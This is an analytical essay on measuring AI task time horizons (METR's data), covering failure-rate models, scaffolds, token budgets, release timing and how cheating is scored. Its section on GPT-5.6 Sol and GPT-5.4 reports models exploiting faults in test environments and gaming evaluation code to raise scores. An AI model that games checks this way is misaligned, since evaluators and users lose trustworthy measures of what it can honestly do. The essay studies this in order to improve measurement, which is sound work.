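The first doubling requires reliability per minute to rise from 99% to 99.5%, and the third requires a rise of only an eighth of a percentage point. But each doubling halves the failure rate, so steady exponential growth in horizons means that the failure rate halves at regular intervals. If a new training method let a model catch half of the mistakes that would otherwise make its attempts fail, its horizon would double at once, on top of any gain from the usual trend.

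On tests of a fixed length, the same improvements can look like progress slowing down or speeding up, depending on that length. Success on one-hour tasks rises by 19 points, then 12, then 7, while success on eight-hour tasks rises by 8, then 21, then 25.

### Where the constant failure rate fits badly

Ord's formula assumes a constant failure rate, which means the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original figures of 15 and 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Later models fit less well, with ratios of 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same task set. Opus 4.5 more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon but barely improved on its 80% horizon. A constant failure rate can't explain this, because any change in the rate multiplies both horizons by the same factor.

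The formula fits people even worse. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would halve every hour and a half, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because he halved the rate with each doubling of task length instead, so the misfit is larger than he reported.

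In February 2026, after another analyst had refitted METR's data, Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, favors a formula with one more parameter:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the original formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The refitted values of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Better models had lower failure rates overall, but k changed little between models. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, which would have explained its short 80% horizon, and was puzzled when it didn't.

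*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* assumes instead that an agent fails when it meets a subtask too hard for it. A longer task has more subtasks, so its hardest one is likely to be harder. The paper models this as a contest. The task gets random draws in proportion to its length, the agent gets draws in proportion to its ability, and the highest draw wins. An agent with horizon h then succeeds on a task of length t with probability h / (h + t), which is METR's curve with the slope b fixed at 0.69. For 14 AI models in METR's early data, the fitted slopes ranged from 0.49 to 0.78. Under this formula, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task.

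For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the four formulas give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | Hardest subtask | METR's curve, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 84% | 74% | 80% | 77% |
| 30 min | 71% | 63% | 67% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% | 14% |

The constant failure rate model clearly differs from the other three on long tasks. Those three are hard to tell apart at the lengths where METR has most of its data. They diverge again at very high reliability, and Ord regards estimates of 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. In a reply to the Bradley–Terry post, he called his own model a first approximation that he expected others to beat. Longer real tasks probably contain both more subtasks and harder ones.

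### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't establish whether an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes for some agent and half have a half-life of four hours. The agent's average success rate is 45% at one hour and 36% at two. If every task had the same constant failure rate, success at two hours would be 45% squared, or 20%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easier tasks, so the failure rate seems to decline as tasks get longer even though it is constant within every task.

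Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task should equal the average chance of succeeding once at an equally demanding two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the single task that matches two one-hour attempts is longer than two hours. If the rate rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the original.

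Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual attempts and found no evidence of a falling rate. No model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. On TH1, the interval was entirely below 1 for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, which suggests a rising rate. On TH1.1, it was entirely below 1 for nine of the ten models with horizons that long, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

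These results assume that attempts are independent once task difficulty is taken into account, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao couldn't check either assumption. A value of k above 1 could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, without any change in the failure rate as an agent works. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

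The value of k affects how much more reliable a model must become to double its horizon. With k = 0.6, the expected number of fatal errors on a given task must fall by 34%. With k = 1 it must fall by half, and with k = 1.5, close to Zhao's median estimate for TH1.1, by 65%. As long as k stays the same from model to model, each doubling requires the same proportional cut. If k changed, the required cut would change too, and a change in k can't be detected from the 50% horizon alone.

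### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether a measurement method could make steady progress look sudden. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. The improvement seemed impossible to predict from the smaller models' results.

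In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for getting nine out of ten digits right. If a model gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, it produces a correct ten-digit answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

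Later work found that partial credit doesn't remove every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tests, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a threshold and then began to improve, even when the scoring could show gradual gains.

METR also scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and its longest tasks behave like the ten-digit answers. Scores on a benchmark of only eight-hour tasks could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, as the failure-rate table shows. Plotting the horizon on a logarithmic axis removes most of this effect, because steady proportional progress produces a straight line under any of the four formulas above. It doesn't remove distortions from the tasks themselves, such as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

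### Does capability have a natural unit?

A critic on an online forum argues that no scale of AI capability has natural units, so scores can show which model is better but not by how much. He includes time horizons in this because, although hours are real units of time, treating them as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. He uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released ten weeks later. Measured this way, the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

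Counting doublings avoids this conclusion, but it is also a choice. The critic found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks a model completes, and each additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling. The exponential growth may therefore come largely from how the time humans need varies with a task's difficulty. Studies of test-takers find that people's response times grow roughly exponentially as questions get harder relative to their ability. If the same holds for METR's tasks, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

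His most important argument about the shape of the trend is that two measures can share an artefact. Both time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose faster from 2024. On METR's tasks, the speedup began at about the point when models had mastered the shortest quarter of the tasks and were starting to make progress on the longer ones. The shortest quarter come from one collection, and most of the longer tasks come from another. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster from that point on. The benchmarks behind the ECI changed at about the same time. Those released from 2024 on distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the earlier ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. Epoch found no speedup on WeirdML, a single benchmark that didn't change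 in this way.

If the critic is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for differences in sharpness, but only if all the benchmarks' success curves have the same basic shape. METR's formula makes no such correction, because it gives each AI model a single slope across all tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis can't settle the matter either, because although it allows tasks of different lengths to bunch together in difficulty, it assumes that all tasks separate strong and weak systems equally sharply.

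The artefact is probably too small to explain the whole speedup. Epoch found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. A 1.5-fold difference in sharpness would produce a smaller speedup than that, even without any correction. The artefact would also bend the trend rather than cause a sudden step. A direct test would track progress on the longer tasks alone, before and after 2024. If models improved on them at the same pace throughout, the speedup would be an artefact of joining two kinds of task.

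The best reply to the critic is that human time has a meaning outside the test. Suppose a company pays someone $60 an hour. An AI saves the company $3 by completing a 3-minute task and $30 by completing a 30-minute task, even if both are equally hard for the AI. A model that crosses the flat stretch can therefore take over much longer pieces of work while being only slightly more able than its predecessor. A chart in hours is useful for judging which work AI can do, but the ability estimates are better for judging how quickly the models themselves are improving.

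The reply is weaker where test tasks differ from real work. The critic notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them by about 20% to finding that it sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data also suggests this. An hour on METR's scale corresponds to an hour of a company's work only if that work resembles METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks.

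## Prompts, scaffolds, token budgets and cheating

The same model can have a longer or shorter measured horizon depending on its instructions, its tools, how much text it may generate and how the evaluators treat rule-breaking. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. If evaluators do this better for one release than for the next, the chart will show a step that training did not produce.

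Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared low and high elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The model solved 33% of the problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. On a METR curve with the average slope of 0.6, the same gain in log-odds would double the horizon twice. The conversion is rough because the tasks differ, but two doublings is twice the largest step between records in 2025.

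### What METR sets for each run

METR first uses a small set of development tasks, separate from those that determine the horizon, to choose a scaffold for the model and fix problems that make it fail for trivial reasons. It then runs the main tasks with limits on time and on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and human reviewers decide how to score runs flagged for possible cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

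METR therefore adapts its set-up to each model. The table shows how differences in each setting could mislead.

| Setting | METR's practice | How it could create a false jump | How it could create a false plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Each scaffold adds its own instructions to those of the task | Only the new model gets advice to check its work | The new model expects a user to answer its questions |
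| Scaffold | Chosen for each model | The new model gets a better scaffold | The new model gets one that suits it badly |
| Tools | Vary with the scaffold | Only the new model gets a good file editor | The new model learned to use different tools in training |
| Token and time limits | Token limits have differed between models | The new model gets a larger budget | The new model writes more and runs out |
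| Reasoning setting | Early models had none, while many recent ones offer several | The old model ran at a low setting and the new one at the highest | The new model runs at a low setting |
| Attempts | About eight per task in 2025, now six | Evaluators start counting only the best attempt | Evaluators start requiring every attempt to succeed |

The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's horizon in the best possible set-up is h, and METR's set-up achieves a fraction e of it. The step between two models then contains an error of

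log₂(e_new / e_old)

doublings. The error is zero if the fraction is the same for both models. If METR achieves 50% for one model and 80% for the next, it adds a false 0.68 doublings, about two and a half months of growth at the latest pace. If the fraction then falls back to 50%, the following step is too small by the same amount.

METR's change from eight attempts to six adds a little noise but no bias, because METR averages the results. Counting only the best attempt would raise the measured horizon. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed half the time on tasks of about 11 hours. The true gain would be much smaller, because attempts at the same task mostly succeed or fail together. Even so, horizons from evaluators who count attempts differently aren't comparable.

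Developers also give evaluators different amounts of time and information. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested its capabilities on five tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up the company's coding scaffold and could read the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). These differences affect how well METR can find and fix a bad set-up, even when its written procedure stays the same.

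### Do product scaffolds give longer horizons?

The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR tests models in the wrong software. Its author thinks much of the recent progress in practical use came from Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, and less from better models. Many users noticed a sudden improvement in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out alongside a major update to Claude Code. According to the essay, METR's chart does not show this improvement because METR runs every model in its own scaffold, Inspect, rather than in these products.

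The essay is wrong about METR's methods. METR can use different scaffolds within Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, and it had tried Claude Code as early as April 2025. But the essay's underlying question is good, since companies have put far more work into their products than METR has put into its scaffolds.

In February, METR (2026) tested the question directly. Most of its measurements use one of two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then runs the highest-rated action.

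Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each developer has optimized its scaffold for its own models.

METR had already measured time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It ran Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, keeping each model's token budget the same in both scaffolds. It then used the bootstrap to estimate how often Claude Code and Codex gave longer horizons than the original scaffolds.

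| Model | METR's scaffold | Product scaffold | Tokens per run | Resamples in which the product did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the comparison was almost exactly a tie. GPT-5 probably did somewhat better in Triframe than in Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

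METR's checks tended to favor Claude Code and Codex. METR looked for tasks on which either product did much worse than METR's own scaffold, found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. The products still did not beat METR's scaffold, so they are unlikely to have a large hidden advantage on METR's tasks.

One reason may be that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. A human user could have told it to start again. So the November improvement may have been real for people working with Claude Code but had little effect on unattended tasks.

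The test can't rule out effects as large as the steps between models that people argue about. METR used the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version specialized for coding. The METR researcher who ran the test doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon, but a doubling would be as large as the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3. The researcher also expected moderate gains from small changes to how METR had connected Claude Code, such as a prompt telling the model not to give up early.

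METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 18% longer than GPT-5's on the same task set 104 days earlier. Taken literally, growth had slowed to one doubling in 14 months. OpenAI had specialized the model for Codex, so a general scaffold might have held it back, but METR saw no major improvement when it tried Codex. Noise is enough to explain the small gain, since the confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and METR considered the result on trend.

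### When the best scaffold depends on the model

Preliminary tests at METR suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. When models differ in this way, the measured jump between their horizons depends on the scaffold. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 2 hours in ReAct and 3 hours in Triframe, and a newer one has 4.5 hours in ReAct and 3.5 in Triframe. The newer model's horizon is 2.25 times as long in ReAct, only 1.17 times as long in Triframe, and 1.5 times as long when each model uses its better scaffold. If the releases were 109 days apart, like GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, these ratios would imply doubling times of 93, 490 and 186 days.

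Using one scaffold for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the scaffold may suit one generation better than another. METR avoids some of this problem by choosing a scaffold for each model, but its staff can only choose from the scaffolds they have, and they may pick the wrong one because the development set is small.

This matters most for the climb from GPT-4o to o1. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, so the kind of model and the kind of scaffold changed at the same time. The scaffold would have to account for a factor of 2.7 to bring the climb down to the pace of the TH1.1 trend since 2023. METR's later comparisons found no scaffold effect close to that size, although recent models may depend less on their scaffolds than early reasoning models did. Running GPT-4o in Triframe would help test this. If its horizon stayed near 5 minutes, the scaffold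 could not explain the jump unless it helped only reasoning models.

The infrastructure change in TH1.1 is a smaller example. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both its old and new software. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The step between them was therefore 0.4 doublings on the old software and 1.1 on the new. Some of this difference is chance. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores, both higher on the old software, which METR took as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the TH1.1 tasks, o3's horizons with the old and new software were almost identical, at 116 and 119 minutes.

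### Token budgets and reasoning settings

If a model runs out of tokens, it fails tasks it might have completed with more. Suppose a model needs half a million tokens for each hour a task takes a human. With a budget of 8 million, it can't finish a task longer than 16 hours, however capable it is. As models improved, their measured horizons would seem to level off near that length. Raising the budget would then produce a jump that reflected progress made over several releases.

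To check whether the token budget limits an agent's score, METR recalculates the score as if the budget had been smaller, counting every run unfinished at that point as a failure. If the score levels off well before the actual budget, more tokens would probably not help much. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the score had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

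This is good evidence that the budget did not hold back Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but a budget that was generous in early 2026 could be too small for TH2. Later models can make progress on much longer tasks, where 8 million tokens may run out, and more capable models may make better use of extra attempts at a problem.

The recalculated scores are also too low for small budgets. METR tells agents how many tokens they have left, so an agent with a smaller budget would probably submit its work sooner. Only new runs, like those with 32 million tokens, can show how an agent performs with a different limit.

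GPT-5 had a budget of 16 million tokens, twice Opus 4.5's. If the extra tokens helped GPT-5, the results understate the step to Opus 4.5. But Triframe uses many of its tokens on advice, rejected proposals and ratings, so GPT-5 may not have taken twice as many actions. Even with equal token limits, two models can do different amounts of useful work, and their costs can differ because developers charge different prices per token.

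Reasoning settings create a similar problem. A higher setting lets a model write more before it acts, which can improve its decisions but uses the budget faster. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 2 hours at a low setting and 2.5 hours at the highest, while a new model has horizons of 1.5 and 8 hours. The new model looks slightly worse at the low setting and 1.7 doublings better at the highest. Both comparisons are correct, but a chart with one point per model can show only one of them.

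Budgets in real use are growing quickly. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, usage more than doubled to $23,000 a day. These totals cover many tasks, so they don't show the budget for any one task. Still, a chart with a fixed small budget could increasingly understate what the heaviest users get from the same models.

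### Progress of the model or of the whole system?

Gains from a better scaffold or a larger token budget confound measurements of how quickly training improves models. They still count as real progress in how much work AI can take over, because a company can use the improved system whatever produced the gain. The critical essay recommends that METR measure both.

The two kinds of progress can be separated by running old and new models in old and new scaffolds. The horizons below are invented.

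| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| New model | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The horizon doubles twice between the old system and the new one. Changing only the model adds one doubling, and changing only the scaffold adds 0.58. The remaining 0.42 doublings appear only when the new model runs in the new scaffold, so neither change accounts for them alone.

This shared gain is likely to matter when a company develops a model and a scaffold together. Testing such a model only in an old, general scaffold may underestimate what training achieved, because the model learned skills it can't use there. But if only the new model gets its specialized scaffold, the comparison attributes all of the engineers' work on the software to training.

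Earlier experience suggests that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. One forum commenter writes that METR worked hard on its early scaffolds and outperformed many commercial ones, but gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train their models better. The commenter also cautions that, with reasoning models, better training got far more out of existing models than people had expected.

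If scaffolds improve gradually, a chart of whole systems will be steeper than a chart of models but just as smooth. If most of the gains from scaffolds come with a few product releases, the system chart will have jumps that the model chart lacks. In its February test, METR found no gain on its tasks from the specialized scaffolds for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Marcus gives scaffolds more credit for recent gains.

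### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

By mid-2026, how evaluators scored cheating could change a model's time horizon far more than the choice of scaffold had in any of METR's comparisons. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct.

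METR counts runs with cheating as failures by default, but it also calculated the results with those runs dropped or counted as successes. The last two columns compare each result with Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, using the 141 days between the release of Opus 4.6 and METR's report on Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of Opus 4.6's horizon | Implied doubling time |
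|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 0.94 | No growth |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 5.9 | 55 days |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – | Over 22 | Under 32 days |

The choice of rule changes the horizon by at least 4.6 doublings, equivalent to more than 16 months of growth at METR's latest pace. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the strict rule puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Progress appears to plateau in the summer of 2026 under that rule, but under either of the other rules, the same runs show a bigger jump than any from one record to the next since o1.

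Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed all of them. Dropping them assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the remaining runs of similar length, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they can't find an honest solution.

An example shows why the differences can be so large. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of its runs, fails honestly in 30% and cheats in 30%. Its success rate is 40% under the strict rule, 57% if evaluators drop the cheating runs, and 70% if they count them as successes. If the log-odds shifted by the same amounts at every length and the slope were 0.6, dropping the cheating runs would put the horizon 1.2 doublings above the strict one, and counting them as successes would put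 it 2.1 doublings above. With a slope of 0.4, the differences would be 1.7 and 3.1 doublings.

Sol's results vary even more because TH1.1 has so few long tasks. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

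The model's ability to solve the tasks honestly probably lies between the estimates from the two extreme rules, as long as METR found nearly all the cheating. That range is too wide to test for a jump. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 29 hours by the date of the report. This lies inside the intervals for both the strict rule and the dropped runs, so Sol's result is compatible with steady growth, a plateau or a large jump.

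METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. Both are reasonable grounds for judging the model's risks, but anyone using Sol to test whether progress is smooth has to leave out the second, because it assumes the trend being tested.

The strict rule also mixes a model's ability with its tendency to cheat. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. A clearer warning could therefore lead the same model to solve some tasks honestly, raising its horizon without any new training. Cheating is a failure for an employer who needs work done within the rules, but a forecaster interested in ability still doesn't know whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

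The problem may have appeared before Sol. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 has a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The article is AI-generated, so its figures need confirmation from METR. If they are right, counting exploits raises GPT-5.4's horizon by 1.2 doublings, enough to beat the record of 12 hours set by Opus 4.6.

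### Comparing two generations on equal terms

To find out how much better one generation is than another, METR would need to test both on the same tasks with the same version of its software. The comparison would also have to meet several other conditions:

- Each model runs in a common scaffold and in the scaffold that suits it best. The evaluators spend the same effort on choosing and adjusting the scaffold for the old model as for the new one.
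- Each model runs at several token budgets and reasoning settings, up to the point where more tokens stop helping. The results also include costs, so that readers can compare the models at equal spending.
- Both models get the same rules about forbidden methods and the same checks for cheating. The evaluators report the horizons under all three scoring rules, and fix faults in the tasks before rerunning both models.
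- The evaluators bootstrap the two models together, on the same resampled tasks.

Testing two models in two scaffolds at two token budgets would take almost 11,000 runs, because six attempts at each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 comes to 1,368 runs for each of the eight combinations.

The older model also has to remain available. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. For the next change of generation, METR would have to reserve enough testing time to rerun the outgoing model in the new set-up before its developer withdraws it.

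## Which models are plotted, and when they are dated

A time-horizon chart has points only for models that developers have released and METR has tested. The same underlying growth can therefore look gradual or stepped, depending on how often new models come out.

Suppose the best achievable horizon doubles steadily every four months. A model released g months after the previous one then has a horizon 2^(g/4) times as long. Users would see a slow climb if releases were monthly, with each horizon 1.19 times the last, but half-yearly releases would look like leaps of 2.8 times after months of no change. Both schedules give eightfold growth over a year, and their points lie on the same line on a logarithmic chart.

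Measurement error adds to the contrast. If each estimate has a 95% interval from half to twice the true horizon, and the errors are independent, about 36% of monthly releases will have a shorter measured horizon than the model before them, compared with 2% of half-yearly releases. So even if two companies improve at the same pace, the one that releases often can appear stuck for several months, while the one that releases twice a year appears to make a breakthrough each time.

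### Which models METR tests

METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity, and it skips some models because it has too few staff. For open-source models, it also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because some of the tasks are private, keeps none of the data.

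Leaving out a weak model makes no difference to a chart of records. Leaving out a strong one merges two steps into one. The eightfold rise from GPT-4o to o1 is an example, because METR also measured three models released in between, and each of them set a record:

| Release | Date | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Multiple of the previous record | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 min | – | – |
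| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 11 min | 2.2 | 33 days |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 19 min | 1.7 | 107 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 22 Oct 2024 | 20 min | 1.05 | about 540 days |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 40 min | 2.0 | 44 days |

The single large jump has become two quick steps with a slower stretch between them. More than a third of the three doublings came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model and came out almost three months before o1-preview. On TH1, its share was about half. Reasoning models were therefore not the only reason the slow year after GPT-4 ended.

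Keeping only the record releases also favors models whose horizons METR happened to overestimate. Suppose several companies release equally capable models, and METR's estimates are typically off by half a doubling in either direction. The highest of two estimates will on average be 0.28 doublings too high, and the highest of four will be 0.51 too high. If horizons double every four months, it takes two months of real progress for the next model to match a record that is half a doubling too high. The chart would then show a jump and a plateau that didn't happen. Repeating the analysis with different selections of models, as Epoch AI did, helps to expose such artifacts.

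### One developer or the whole frontier?

When several companies compete, records come more often, so each step should be smaller. This holds in METR's TH1.1 horizons for 2024 to early 2026, where the average step was 0.7 doublings for the two leading companies together and about 1.2 for each alone. But smaller steps don't guarantee a straighter line. The table gives the typical distance (root mean square) of models from the trend line fitted to each series.

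| Series | Models | Doubling time | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 | 7 | 98 days | 0.17 doublings |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | 6 | 94 days | 0.38 doublings |
| Records from either company, GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 | 11 | 97 days | 0.32 doublings |

Anthropic's series is the smoothest, while OpenAI's is a little rougher than the combined frontier. All three grow at nearly the same pace. The combined frontier switches between companies whose models are at different points in their own cycles, and it includes estimates from both that are too high by chance.

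How smooth Anthropic's progress looks, however, depends on which of its models are counted. The series above leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released on 29 September 2025. On TH1, the horizon was 86 minutes for Opus 4, 122 for Sonnet 4.5 and 289 for Opus 4.5. Without Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubles every 106 days between the two Opus models. Including it gives a doubling time of 258 days before its release and 45 days after. A fair comparison has to use models of similar size and price, or include all of them, in which case cheaper models will sometimes look like plateaus.

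The frontier's growth rate can change even when no company's does. Suppose one company's horizons double every six months, while a rival starts two doublings behind but doubles every three months. The frontier follows the first company for a year, until the rival catches up, and then grows twice as fast. This slope change matters to anyone tracking what the best available AI can do, but it isn't evidence that AI research has sped up, because each company improved at a constant rate throughout.

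### What a delay does to the chart

A model finishes training weeks or months before its release. In between, the company may use it internally and give selected customers or evaluators a preview. METR usually publishes its estimate after the release. Progress can look much faster or slower depending on which of these dates is used. METR posted its estimate for GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026 and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so the record on its web page doubled in 16 days, although the models were released 56 days apart.

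If every model waited equally long for release, the whole trend line would move to the right and its slope would stay the same. Only changes in the wait matter. If the older model waited L₁ months between the end of training and release, and the newer one L₂, a chart of release dates puts the newer model

(L₂ − L₁) / D

doublings too low relative to the older one, where D is the doubling time in months.

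In this invented example, a company finishes training a model every three months and normally releases each one a month later. The models' task horizons double every four months. The company holds model C back for two extra months.

| Model | Training ends | 50% horizon | Normal release | Implied doubling time | Release if C is late | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 1 hour | Month 1 | – | Month 1 | – |
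| B | Month 3 | 1.7 hours | Month 4 | 4 months | Month 4 | 4 months |
| C | Month 6 | 2.8 hours | Month 7 | 4 months | Month 9 | 6.7 months |
| D | Month 9 | 4.8 hours | Month 10 | 4 months | Month 10 | 1.3 months |
| E | Month 12 | 8 hours | Month 13 | 4 months | Month 13 | 4 months |

Progress seems to slow before C and then speed up fivefold, even though the company's research has not changed. Canceling C has a milder effect. The record stays at 1.7 hours for six months and then rises 2.8 times at once, but the implied doubling time across that gap is still four months. Calculating a doubling time, which takes the length of the gap into account, therefore corrects for a canceled release but not for a late one.

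Reuters reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* compares it with GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in early September. At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would grow 1.6-fold in the two and a half months between those releases. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out halfway between them, users would have seen two steps of about 1.3-fold each instead.

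The estimated pace of progress from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview depends on how the two models are dated. The two months in the title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* run from the release of Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the delay between finishing a model and making it public was two months longer for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos Preview, the gain took four months, and the pace was half as fast. If the delay was one month longer for Mythos Preview, the gain took only one month. METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, so the horizon on its chart belongs to a somewhat older model than the announcement date suggests.

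Anthropic had an even larger gap between its internal and released models that summer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi compares scores on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anyone who saw only the first two scores would have concluded that progress had stalled, and would then have seen a jump of 12.5 points if Anthropic had later released Model 2. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it was specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

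Testing every company's best internal model on fixed dates would remove most of these distortions. METR did this once, for a different purpose. In the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. Quarterly tests would produce a series unaffected by release schedules, although a model that finished training a week after one test date would not be tested until the next.

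### METR's study inside Anthropic

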